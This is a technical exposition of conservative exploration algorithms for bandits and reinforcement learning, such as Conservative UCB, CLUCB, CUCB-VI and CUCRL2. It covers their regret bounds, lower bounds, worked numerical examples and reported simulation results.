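The proof assumes that all confidence intervals are valid, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. The promise then holds because the test in step 4 uses a lower bound on the true budget. To bound the regret, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the best arm and arm $i$. After about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ tries, the interval of arm $i$ is so narrow that its upper bound falls below the best arm's mean, and the learner stops choosing it. This limits the regret from exploration as it does for an unconstrained learner. The remaining task is to count the baseline plays.

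Consider the last time the learner played the baseline. It did so because the estimated budget was too small for the optimistic arm, so everything that the baseline had added was still less than what the other arms had used up. Apart from a small constant,

$$\alpha\mu_0 T_0 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[T_i\big((1-\alpha)\mu_0-\mu_i\big) + \sqrt{L\,T_i}\right]$$

The first part in the bracket is the arm's true loss relative to the floor. The second is the margin the learner keeps because it is unsure of the arm's mean. If an arm is clearly bad, the limit on $T_i$ keeps the whole bracket below about $6L/\Delta_i$. A good arm can be played indefinitely, but its mean is above the floor, so the first part is negative and falls in proportion to $T_i$. The second part grows only as $\sqrt{T_i}$, so the bracket reaches a maximum and then declines. The total over the other arms is therefore bounded,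 and a limited number of baseline plays can offset it.

Each baseline play costs $\Delta_0$ in regret. Multiplying the count by this cost gives a penalty of

$$\frac{6L}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(\frac{\Delta_0}{m_1}+\cdots+\frac{\Delta_0}{m_K}\right)$$

plus a much smaller term, where $m_i$ is the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$. No fraction in the sum can exceed 2, because $m_i$ is at least half of $\Delta_0$. That gives the order $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$ whatever the gaps are. If the baseline is nearly optimal, the penalty can be much smaller. An arm that falls 0.3 short of the best contributes only 1/30 to the sum when the baseline falls 0.01 short. The learner rejects such an arm after a few tries and loses little while it saves up for them.

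### Why some of the cost is unavoidable

No algorithm can avoid an extra regret of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the worst case. Suppose that every other arm is worse than the baseline by a small amount $\Delta$, but that any one of them could instead be better by $\Delta$. Distinguishing these cases takes at least $1/(4\Delta^2)$ tries of each arm. Each try loses $\Delta$, so the tests lose at least $K/(4\Delta)$ in total. The promise permits a total loss of $\alpha\mu_0 n$, which the tests would use up if $\Delta = K/(4\alpha\mu_0 n)$. A learner that keeps the promise may therefore have to test some arm too little. If that arm is the better one, the learner earns $\Delta$ less than it could in a large share of the $n$ rounds, so its regret is on the order of $n\Delta = K/(4\alpha\mu_0)$.

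The exact theorem of Wu and colleagues puts the regret, for some choice of the other arms' means, at no less than the larger of

$$\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,\alpha\mu_0} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{\sqrt{16e+8}}$$

where $16e+8$ is about 51. It applies to algorithms that keep the promise in expectation whatever the other arms' means are. Rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, and $\mu_0$ must not be too close to 0 or 1. The required distance is $\sqrt{K/n}$ times the larger of $1/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$ and about 1.8. With four other arms, a 10% tolerance and 10,000 rounds, it is about 0.04.

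Conservative UCB is nearly optimal in the sense that its upper bound grows with $K$, $\alpha$ and $\mu_0$ in the same way as the lower bound, apart from the logarithmic factor $L$. But the lower bound is small. For the example just given, with a baseline worth 0.5, the first expression is 1.6 and the second is 28. The constraint dominates the lower bound only when the tolerance is below about 0.6%.

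### Unknown baselines and hostile rewards

Wu and colleagues also analyze a learner that doesn't know $\mu_0$. It estimates the baseline's mean like any other arm's and uses the upper bound on that mean to compute the floor. This raises the 6 in the penalty to a 7 and adds the usual regret from learning about one more arm. The effect is small because every baseline play also provides data about $\mu_0$. After $4L/\Delta_0^2$ baseline plays, the error in $\mu_0$ is at most half the baseline gap, which is too small to change the argument much. If the learner plays the baseline fewer times than that, those plays add little regret.

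The budget constraint adds more regret if the rewards don't come from fixed probabilities. In an *adversarial* bandit problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent designs to exploit the algorithm. Wu and colleagues assume that the baseline always pays $\mu_0$ in this setting. Their learner follows a standard adversarial algorithm whenever the rewards already received are enough to meet the floor for the next round, and otherwise plays the baseline.

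When the arms' means are fixed, the amount of the allowance that exploration uses grows only logarithmically. An adversarial algorithm guarantees only that its regret after $t$ rounds is below roughly $C\sqrt{t}$, where $C$ depends on the number of arms. The allowance $\alpha\mu_0 t$ overtakes $C\sqrt{t}$ at $t = C^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, and until then the learner may have to return to the baseline. The penalty is therefore proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 400 instead of 20 in the running example. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the problem is this hard or whether a better algorithm or proof would reduce the penalty.

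### An experiment and a bound of 23,000

In simulations comparing Conservative UCB with ordinary UCB, the baseline has a mean reward of 0.5, one other arm has 0.6, and three have 0.4. Each plotted point is an average of about 4,000 runs. With the number of rounds fixed at 10,000, Conservative UCB falls further behind UCB as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. With the tolerance fixed at 10%, Conservative UCB has higher regret per round at first, but comes close to UCB as the number of rounds grows.

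Knowing $\mu_0$ in advance made a relatively small difference, as the theory predicts. Some of that difference arises because a learner given $\mu_0$ has one fewer arm to learn about, which helps even at a tolerance of 100%, where there is effectively no safety constraint. Wu and colleagues also tested Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the floor only at the end of the run. It had low regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds.

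It is tempting to use the regret bound to predict such a run. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 1/n$ and the simple interval width from step 1, $L$ is about 76.5. The 0.6 arm contributes 1 to the sum in the penalty and each 0.4 arm contributes 0.5, so the sum is 2.5. The penalty comes to

$$\frac{6\times 76.5}{0.1\times 0.5}\times 2.5 \approx 23{,}000$$

But the worst arm is only 0.2 below the best, so a learner that played it in all 10,000 rounds would have a regret of 2,000. A learner that always played the baseline would have a regret of 1,000. If $\delta$ stays at $1/n$, the full bound drops below the regret of playing only the baseline after about 380,000 rounds. The bound is therefore useless as a forecast for a run of 10,000 rounds, but it shows how regret grows as the tolerance shrinks or the number of arms rises.

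In a rough calculation that sets each observed average equal to the true mean, a learner using the simple interval width plays the baseline in about 8,500 of the 10,000 rounds and ends with a regret of about 990, so it gains almost nothing by exploring. Wu and colleagues recommend a narrower width in practice, which grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of tries. With that width, the learner plays the baseline in about 3,400 rounds and its regret is about 500. The promise is the same in both cases, so the difference in regret comes only from the precision of the learner's estimates.

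### Better estimates of the same budget

Garcelon and colleagues confirmed in simulations that imprecise estimates cause much of the extra regret. They gave a version of Conservative UCB access to its true budget, which a real learner can only estimate. This version had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while the normal version had much more.

Garcelon and colleagues make two changes to Conservative UCB, the first of which concerns past rewards. Conservative UCB adds up a separate pessimistic estimate for each arm, as if every arm had been lucky so far. Garcelon and colleagues instead start from the total reward the learner actually received and subtract one margin for luck. Good and bad luck partly cancel in a total, so the margin grows only as the square root of the number of exploratory rounds, however many arms there are. Suppose the learner in the example has tried each of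 its four arms 250 times. Under the simple width, Conservative UCB sets aside about 420 for uncertainty about those rounds, while the new margin is about 240. The learner would need 3,600 rounds of baseline play to make up the difference.

The second change is in how the algorithm chooses an arm. Conservative UCB either plays the optimistic arm or falls back on the baseline, even if a third arm would pass the budget test and be informative. The new algorithm plays the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the test, unless the baseline's mean is higher than that bound. Wu and colleagues had suggested falling back on the arm with the highest lower bound, but that rule favors arms the learner already knows a lot about.

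Garcelon and colleagues tested both changes on 70 random problems with ten arms, a 5% tolerance and a million rounds. They report results for the problem on which their full algorithm had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the new margin alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Their theoretical regret bound doesn't show this gain, since it has the same order as the earlier bounds. The worst-case bound couldn't have been much better, because Conservative UCB already nearly matches the lower bound.

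### Actions that share information

So far, trying one page has taught the learner nothing about the others. Learning about each page separately is impractical when a site has thousands of pages, or when the best page depends on the visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* assumes that $d$ numbers, called *features*, describe each action in its current context, and that the action's expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, but they are the same for all actions, so each reward it gets from exploring helps it estimate the expected reward of every action.

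The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weight vectors that are consistent with the data, and the set contains the true vector with high probability. It finds the optimistic action by choosing the action and vector that together give the highest reward. For the budget test, it finds the vector in the set that gives the lowest total reward for its past exploration and the proposed action. It plays the action if the promise would hold even then. This test is less pessimistic than one that assumes the worst about each action separately, because the same vector has to apply to all the exploratory rounds.

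CLUCB retreats to the baseline in only a limited number of rounds, and this limit doesn't grow with the length of the run. The paper presents this as an improvement on the penalty in Wu and colleagues' bound, which contains a logarithm of $n$. But the new limit is proportional to

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha r_l\,(\Delta_l+\alpha r_l)}$$

where $r_l$ is the baseline's lowest expected reward in any round and $\Delta_l$ its smallest gap to the best action. If the baseline is sometimes optimal, $\Delta_l$ is zero and the penalty grows as $1/\alpha^2$. The constants are large too. With four features, a smallest gap of 0.1, $\alpha r_l = 0.05$ and typical values for the other quantities, the theorem allows about 130 million baseline rounds.

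CLUCB did far better than this in simulations with 100 actions, four features and 40,000 rounds, where the baseline was the tenth-best action. Its regret per round was constant at first, while it played the baseline, and then fell towards that of the unconstrained algorithm. CLUCB satisfied the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds at every tolerance tested. The unconstrained algorithm violated it in many of those rounds, especially when the tolerance was small.

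A second version of CLUCB handles a baseline whose rewards are unknown. It also learns from baseline rounds, but even extensive data from a baseline may not reveal the weights. For example, if the current site always shows short headlines, its records contain little information about long ones.

### Costs that a neural network predicts

A weighted sum can't represent every reward, and confidence sets are hard to construct for a neural network. Neural UCB, a well-known attempt, can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case, so adding a budget test to it would not be enough. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2024) avoids confidence sets and requires only a prediction method whose total squared error stays close to that of the best function in a chosen class.

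Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, works with costs instead of rewards. It gives the action with the lowest predicted cost the highest probability, and each other action a probability of

$$\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,(\text{its predicted cost}-\text{the lowest predicted cost})}$$

where $K$ is now the number of all actions and $\gamma$ grows as the learner gathers data. With four actions and $\gamma = 100$, an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best has a 7% chance and one that looks 0.5 worse has about 2%. The learner draws an action and checks it against the budget. For this it adds up the predicted costs of its exploration and a safety margin for prediction errors. After $m$ exploratory rounds the margin is at least $16\sqrt{m}$, which exceeds the largest possible total cost of those rounds until $m$ reaches 256. In practice the learner must therefore begin with a long stretch of baseline play.

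Deb and colleagues use a neural network as the predictor and prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{Kn} + K/\alpha$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their variant C-FastCB replaces $n$ in the first term with the total loss of the best policy, which helps when good actions have almost no loss. The $K/\alpha$ term requires the baseline to have a positive gap in every round. If the smallest gap is zero, the penalty grows as $1/\alpha^2$, because the theorem contains the same kind of denominator as CLUCB's.

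When performance is measured in costs instead of rewards, the learner must keep its total cost within $1+\alpha$ times the baseline's. Suppose the baseline earns 0.9 out of 1 per round, which is a cost of 0.1. A 10% tolerance allows a loss of 0.09 per round if it applies to rewards, but only 0.01 if it applies to costs. The cost constraint therefore allows less exploration as the baseline gets better.

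### Many related tasks

An operator may have many related problems at once, such as one recommendation task per user. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) assume that each task has its own $d$ weights, all generated from a few ($r$) shared patterns. For $M$ tasks, they prove a total regret of order $\sqrt{rnM}$, compared with $dM\sqrt{n}$ when each task learns separately. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two shared patterns, as in their simulations, the second expression is about 700 times the first.

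Lin and Moothedath require each action to meet the floor by itself, so the learner has no budget to save or spend. It first plays the baseline's actions with a small random change mixed in. This works for a dose or a power setting, but a site can't show a page that is 95% one design and 5% another. The learner then estimates the shared patterns and plays the action that looks best. The regret proof treats the features of the chosen actions as independent Gaussian draws, which is hard to reconcile with choosing the best-looking action every time. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive after the first phase, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks from the formula.

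### Learning from comparisons

All of these algorithms need a numerical reward. Many systems instead have people choose the better of two items, because people compare more reliably than they rate. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the budget to this feedback. It assumes that each item has a hidden utility and that the probability of preferring one item to another is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the difference between their utilities.

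The learner can't tell from comparisons where zero lies on the utility scale, so a percentage of utility would be meaningless. The promise instead uses an item's *score*, the probability that it would beat the best item available. The best item scores 0.5, and an item whose utility is 0.5 lower scores about 0.38. In each round the learner earns the higher score of the two items it shows, and its total must stay above $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the scores unchanged, which avoids the problem that rating scales cause for ordinary percentage promises. But the worse item doesn't count, so a pair that contains the baseline is always safe, however bad the other item is.

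CLUCB's budget test can fail when the learner observes only comparisons between items. The test requires a lower bound on the total utility of past choices, but comparisons can't reveal any part of the utility that all items share, so the bound may stay too low forever. Deb and colleagues construct an example in which regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the learner knows the baseline's utility exactly. Falling back on the baseline also stops the learner from gathering the information it needs, because comparing the baseline with itself produces a coin flip.

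MaxInP-BC, an algorithm for linear utilities, first discards every item that is clearly worse than another. It then proposes the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain. It uses that uncertainty to compute a limit $c$ on how far the pair can fall short of the best item. The better item in the pair then has a score of at least $1/2 - c/4$, and the algorithm uses this bound in the budget test. If the test fails, the algorithm shows the baseline with the remaining item whose comparison to the baseline is most uncertain. This comparison has at least half the uncertainty of the rejected pair, so the algorithm keeps learning while it builds up its budget.

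The regret bound again has an ordinary term that grows as $\sqrt{n}$ and a penalty that doesn't grow with $n$, this time proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. Both terms also depend on how flat the logistic function is at its ends, because the learner gains little information from comparing very unequal items. If utilities can differ by up to 4, this flatness alone multiplies the penalty by about 3,200. A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles more general utilities and uses the same kind of randomized choice as C-SquareCB.

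Deb and colleagues compared each algorithm with its unconstrained counterpart on 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds. The safety ratio is the learner's cumulative credit divided by the baseline's cumulative score. The table gives the ratio's lowest average over the 50 problems.

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.862 |
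| Time below the requirement, unconstrained | about 100 rounds | about 190 rounds |
| Lowest ratio, conservative | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret, conservative relative to unconstrained | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret, baseline only relative to conservative | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

The conservative algorithms left most of their allowance unused. MaxInP-BC was allowed to fall 5% behind the baseline but never fell more than 0.9% behind on average. BTIGW-BC was never behind on average, although it had higher regret. When the tolerance was 5% or more, or there were only ten items to choose from, BTIGW-BC matched or beat its unconstrained version.

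These ratios are averages over problems, but the promise applies to each run, so a single run could have fallen below the requirement without showing up in the table. The theorems don't rule this out for the tested versions, because Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms on separate simulations and reduced the confidence widths of MaxInP-BC to 5% of what the proof requires. They acknowledge that the safety in these experiments is an empirical result.

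## How to keep the same budget when actions have later consequences

Wu and colleagues expected strategies like Conservative UCB to work in reinforcement learning too. The learner can still choose optimistically, check its budget and fall back on the baseline. But in a Markov decision process, an action also affects which state the learner reaches next. A factory that skips maintenance saves money this week but has worn-out machines next month, when even the baseline policy would have to begin with expensive repairs. The learner therefore has to judge a whole policy before running it, while it is still unsure where each action leads.

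In this section, $K$ is again the number of episodes and $H$ the number of steps in each. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

### A cautious value for a whole policy

Small uncertainties about single steps can add up to a large uncertainty about a policy. Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 only if ten steps in a row succeed. It estimates from its data that each step succeeds with probability 0.9, but the true probability could be between 0.8 and 1. Its best estimate of the policy's value is then 0.35, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.

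In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon and colleagues compute a lower bound on a policy's value by working backwards from the last step. Their algorithm for fixed-length episodes is CUCB-VI, a conservative version of a standard optimistic algorithm called UCB-VI. The learner keeps an average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and observed transition frequencies $\hat p(s'|s,a)$ for every state and action. The pessimistic value of policy $\pi$ from step $h$ onwards is

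$$\underline{v}_h(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a|s)\left[\hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'|s,a)\,\underline{v}_{h+1}(s')\right]$$

with $\underline{v}_{H+1} = 0$. The margin $b(s,a)$ covers errors in both estimates. It shrinks as the learner tries the action more often, but it is proportional to $H$, because a mistake about the next state can affect all the remaining rewards. To find the optimistic policy, the learner adds the margin instead of subtracting it and picks the best action in each state.

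Before episode $k$, CUCB-VI checks whether

$$\sum_{j \in E} \underline{v}^{\pi_j} + \underline{v}^{\pi_k} + n_b V^{\pi_b} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}$$

where $E$ is the set of earlier exploratory episodes, $n_b$ is the number of earlier baseline episodes, and $\pi_k$ is the optimistic policy. If the inequality holds, the learner runs $\pi_k$ for the whole episode. Otherwise it runs the baseline. This is essentially the bandit test with policies in place of arms, and it works because every episode starts afresh. Whatever state the last policy ended in, the next baseline episode adds its full $\alpha V^{\pi_b}$ to the budget.

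Garcelon and colleagues assume that the learner knows the baseline's value and that this value is positive. They prove that, with high probability, CUCB-VI keeps the promise after every episode and plays the baseline in at most about

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\alpha V^{\pi_b}\left(\Delta_0 + \alpha V^{\pi_b}\right)}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms of $K$. (If the starting state varies, the baseline's lowest value and smallest gap replace $V^{\pi_b}$ and $\Delta_0$.) The rest of the regret is that of unconstrained UCB-VI, of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

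The experiment tested the algorithm on a three-by-four grid with ten steps per episode and a 5% tolerance. The agent loses 2 points for each ordinary step, gains 10 at the goal and loses 20 in a trap. Unconstrained UCB-VI was below the floor for 83% of the first 300 episodes. The theorem is of no use for predicting a run of this size because, with its constants included, it allows well over a billion baseline episodes, and the experiment had about 3,000.

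Rescaling the rewards loosens the tolerance, as it did with the joke ratings. If −20 points become 0 and 10 points become 1, the baseline, which walks around the trap, earns at least 6 per episode. The 5% tolerance is then at least 0.3 per episode, or 9 points on the original scale. A step into the trap earns 18 points less than an ordinary step, so the tolerance allows one such step every two episodes.

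### When the environment never resets

Some tasks, such as running a warehouse or a factory, don't restart after $H$ steps. For these, Garcelon and colleagues measure a policy by its *gain*, the average reward per step in the long run. The starting state still affects early rewards, and a policy's *span* is the difference in total reward between its best and worst starting states. Over $t$ steps, the policy's expected total reward is within one span of $t$ times its gain.

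A learner that returns to the baseline may do so from a worse state than the baseline would have reached by itself, so playing the baseline doesn't necessarily add to the budget right away. Garcelon and colleagues therefore define the promise from the original starting state. At every step, the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the learner chose must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's expected total over the same period.

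Their algorithm, CUCRL2, divides time into stretches and keeps to one policy in each. At the start of a stretch it does the following:

1. It uses all its data, including data from baseline play, to compute confidence intervals for the rewards and transition probabilities.
2. It finds the optimistic policy, which has the highest gain in any environment that fits those intervals.
3. It computes the lowest gain that this policy could have in such an environment, together with the corresponding span.
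4. It checks whether the promise would still hold with these pessimistic figures. If so, it plays the optimistic policy for the stretch, and otherwise the baseline.

Apart from small numerical errors, the check in step 4 is

$$\sum_j \left(T_j\, g_j^- - \mathrm{sp}_j\right) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(T g_b + \mathrm{sp}_b\right)$$

where $T_j$ is the length of stretch $j$, $g_j^-$ and $\mathrm{sp}_j$ are the pessimistic gain and span of its policy, $g_b$ and $\mathrm{sp}_b$ are the baseline's known gain and span, and $T$ is the total number of steps. The learner can't know the length of the new stretch in advance, because the stretch ends once the learner has doubled its data on some action in some state. CUCRL2 solves this by never letting a stretch exceed the previous one by more than one step. If the policy might earn less than the floor requires, the check assumes that the stretch lasts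 as long as this rule allows.

The total regret of CUCRL2 grows as $\sqrt{T}$, like that of the unconstrained algorithm UCRL2. But the number of baseline steps may also grow as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas in bandits and fixed-length episodes it grows only logarithmically. One reason is that the check subtracts a span for every stretch. Each stretch can be at most one step longer than the one before, so 70,000 steps require at least 374 stretches. If each had a span of 0.651, the baseline's span in one of the experiments, the deductions would total about 243. A baseline with a gain of 0.565 would need about 4,300 steps to offset that at a 10% tolerance.

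#### What the guarantee assumes about getting back

The theorem for CUCRL2 requires the environment to be *ergodic*, meaning that every policy must eventually reach every state from every other state. UCRL2 requires only that some policy can do so. Suppose a repair fixes a broken machine in one step, while a machine left alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering at each step. Under a policy that never repairs it, the machine takes 1,000 steps on average to recover. If an unrepaired machine never recovered, the environment would not be ergodic, even though a repair would still take one step.

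The stronger assumption comes from evaluating policies pessimistically. For an upper bound on what is achievable, we can use the fastest route out of a bad state, but for a lower bound on a particular policy, we have to use the route that policy takes. The bound on baseline play therefore contains the square of the *worst-case diameter*, the longest average travel time between two states under any policy, which is at least 1,000 in the machine example. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this dependence. For now, the guarantee excludes any environment with a state from which the learner can't return, although such states are often the main reason for wanting a guarantee.

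#### Inventory and maintenance

In a simulated warehouse with room for six items, the baseline policy had a gain of 0.565 and the best policy 0.603. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 first followed the baseline policy, then mixed it with exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It moved through these phases sooner when the tolerance was larger. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint at any tolerance tested, while UCRL2 often did, especially when the tolerance was small.

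A second simulation modeled the maintenance of several machines that share a load. It had 121 states, a baseline gain of 0.82, a best gain of 0.89 and a tolerance of only 0.1%. UCRL2 violated the constraint for 53% of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 never violated it but learned more slowly.

In the inventory experiments, CUCRL2 re-evaluated all its past policies with the latest data before each check. This gives a better estimate of the budget, much as Conservative UCB revalues past plays whenever an interval narrows. But the proof of the regret bound doesn't cover this version, because the proof requires each policy's estimate to depend only on data from before that policy ran.

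### How large a budget learning needs

The penalty for CUCB-VI comes from a long calculation specific to that algorithm. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* replaces the calculation with a short argument that works for almost any learner with fixed-length episodes. The argument needs only a bound on the learner's regret without the constraint.

Let $\kappa = \alpha V^{\pi_b}$ be the shortfall that the promise permits per episode. (Earlier, $\kappa$ was an allowance for the whole run.) An exploratory episode with policy $\pi$ changes the budget by its value minus the floor:

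$$V^{\pi} - (1-\alpha)V^{\pi_b} = (\Delta_0 + \kappa) - (V^* - V^{\pi})$$

The last bracket is the episode's regret to the best policy. Suppose an ordinary learner has a total regret of at most $\xi\sqrt{m}$ in its first $m$ exploratory episodes, for some constant $\xi$. By then it has used up at most

$$\xi\sqrt{m} - (\Delta_0 + \kappa)\,m$$

of the budget. The square root rises faster at first, but the linear term eventually overtakes it. The maximum occurs at $\sqrt{m} = \xi/(2(\Delta_0+\kappa))$, so the largest budget that the learner can ever need is

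$$\frac{\xi^2}{4(\Delta_0+\kappa)}$$

Each baseline episode adds $\kappa$, so dividing by $\kappa$ gives the number of baseline episodes. Each of these costs $\Delta_0$ in regret. The total price of the promise is therefore

$$\frac{\xi^2\,\Delta_0}{4\kappa(\Delta_0+\kappa)}$$

We can check the formula against run C from the earlier example, which has $\Delta_0 = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$ and loses 0.4 in each of 40 exploratory episodes and nothing afterwards. The smallest $\xi$ that covers these losses satisfies $\xi^2 = 6.4$. The formula then gives 213 baseline episodes, which add 21.3 to the regret. Run C actually needed 200, which added 20.

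The number of episodes $K$ doesn't appear in the result. By the bound, the learner in the example is furthest behind after about 71 exploratory episodes and has made up the whole deficit after about 284. From then on, its average value is above the floor, so the promise no longer restricts it, and a run of a million episodes needs no more baseline play than a run of a thousand. BudgetFirst's wait grows with the length of the run only because its calculation leaves out the reward the learner collects during the run. However, $\xi$ usually contains logarithms. If an algorithm widens its confidence intervals for longer runs, as CUCB-VI does, the amount of baseline play required keeps growing with $\ln K$.

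The simplest algorithm based on this argument, Budget-Exploration, plays the baseline for the calculated number of episodes and then runs the ordinary learner without checks. It requires the value of $\Delta_0$, which an operator rarely knows. Setting $\Delta_0$ to zero in the formula for the wait is safe but wasteful. In the example, it triples the number of baseline episodes to 640. A second algorithm, LCBCE, avoids this problem by checking lower confidence bounds before each episode, as CUCB-VI does. Its regret bound has the same order as that of Budget-Exploration, provided that the total error of the lower bounds grows only as $\sqrt{m}$.

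### The bound for tabular problems and its limits

A problem is *tabular* if the learner can keep a separate record for each state and action. The best unconstrained algorithms for such problems have a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Putting $\xi^2 = H^3SA$ into the formula gives a total regret of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + \frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}$$

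up to constants and logarithms. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, use the same bound as the point of comparison for StepMix, their algorithm for a floor in every single episode. Compared with the earlier analysis of CUCB-VI, the penalty is smaller by a factor of $H^2S$, which is 1,200 for the grid with the trap.

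The framework paper also proves a lower bound with the same two terms, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The proof reverses the budget calculation, starting from an environment where any learner must lose at least about $\xi\sqrt{m}$ in $m$ exploratory episodes. To cover that deficit at its largest, the learner needs a budget of order $\xi^2/(\Delta_0+\kappa)$, which it can build only by playing the baseline. It must either play the baseline often enough, losing $\Delta_0$ each time, or break the promise.

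This lower bound applies to learners that keep the cumulative promise with high probability. It holds for runs of at least $SA$ episodes, with enough further episodes to fit the required baseline play. It is for the worst environment for each learner, so a particular problem can be much easier.

The model behind the tabular result also assumes that choosing the baseline gives a fixed, known reward and ends the episode immediately, so the learner finds out nothing about the environment. A real baseline passes through states that the learner also needs to understand. CUCRL2 uses data from baseline episodes, while CUCB-VI as published discards them. If the baseline visits useful states, I expect a learner that uses its data to need a smaller budget than the lower bound suggests.

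For problems too large for a table, the framework covers *low-rank* Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions depend on $d$ known features of each state and action through unknown weights. The bound then doesn't depend on the number of states. The penalty is proportional to $d^3H^4$ for the algorithm and $d^2H^3$ in the lower bound, which leaves a gap of a factor of $dH$.

### Checking the budget without a model

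A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so it can't keep a table of transition frequencies. Many algorithms don't need this table because they don't model the environment, but most can't perform the budget check. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of acting optimally from each state onwards, whereas the check needs the value of a particular policy that may be far from optimal.

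*Importance sampling* estimates this value from episodes that other policies produced. Suppose the learner has stored $n$ episodes, produced by policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$. To evaluate a new policy $\pi$, it multiplies the total reward of each stored episode by the weight

$$w = \frac{\prod_{h}\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{h}\pi_i(a_h|s_h)}$$

and takes the average. Episodes that are more likely under the new policy count for more. The probability of an episode also depends on the environment's transitions, but these appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The learner therefore needs to know only its own action probabilities.

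*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) uses this estimate to turn policy search into a bandit problem in which each policy is an arm. Its algorithm, Conservative OPTIMIST, follows the same steps as Conservative UCB, with confidence bounds from importance sampling. A few huge weights could dominate the average, so the algorithm caps them. The cap, which rises as data accumulate, makes the estimate slightly biased but much more stable.

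The width of the confidence interval depends on how closely the new policy's episodes resemble the stored ones. The regret bound, which grows as $\sqrt{K}$, assumes that a measure of this mismatch never exceeds a fixed limit. That limit can be enormous, although Azize and Gaizi consider their assumptions easy to meet. Suppose all stored episodes come from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses one of them 90% of the time. The mismatch is 1.64 for one step, about 141 for ten steps and about $3\times 10^{21}$ for a hundred. At ten steps, the learner needs about 141 times as much data as it would if the policies were the same.

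One way to avoid this is to draw the policy's parameters at random once per episode and learn the distribution they come from. The weight then compares only the probabilities of the drawn parameters, so it isn't a product over all the steps. But searching over continuous parameters is still difficult. The version with a proof checks a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of parameters $d$.

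Azize and Gaizi tested their algorithm on the inventory problem with a 10% tolerance. The unconstrained learner did worse than the baseline throughout because it could only use linear policies, while good policies for this problem reorder when stock falls below a threshold. The conservative version stayed close to the baseline. The budget check therefore limited the damage from a badly chosen set of policies, but the learner had nothing to gain from exploring.

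*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi et al., 2023) improves the analysis behind the earlier bound for a finite set of policies, where the penalty was proportional to the number of policies, as if each were a separate arm. The new penalty has the form $\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$, as in the tabular bound, multiplied by a factor for the mismatch between policies. On a small grid, neither the paper's algorithm, COPTIMIST, nor CUCB-VI ever violated the baseline constraint. CUCB-VI had lower regret, as expected in a problem small enough for a tabular method.

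Daoudi and colleagues also tested COPTIMIST on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. CUCB-VI can't run on this task because the car's position and speed are continuous. COPTIMIST did almost as well as its unconstrained version without violating the constraint, but the tolerance was 50%. The confidence margins used in the proof also made the learner too cautious, so the experiment capped them at a hand-picked value, and the guarantee doesn't cover the capped version.

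### What deep learning gives up

For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues keep the same procedure but replace its parts. Any standard deep-learning algorithm can propose a policy. A separate neural network estimates the policy's value by *fitted Q-evaluation*, which uses stored data to learn how much reward the policy would collect from each state. To get a cautious estimate, they repeat the evaluation on different samples of the data and measure how much the result varies.

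This last step has two versions. *Bootstrapping* resamples the stored data many times and derives an interval from the spread of the estimates. These intervals become valid only as the amount of data grows without limit, which is a problem because exploration is most dangerous at the start. The other version trains an *ensemble* of five evaluator networks and subtracts $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of their estimates from the average, but it has no theoretical interval. If all five networks make the same error on an unfamiliar policy, the standard deviation is small, and so is the safety margin.

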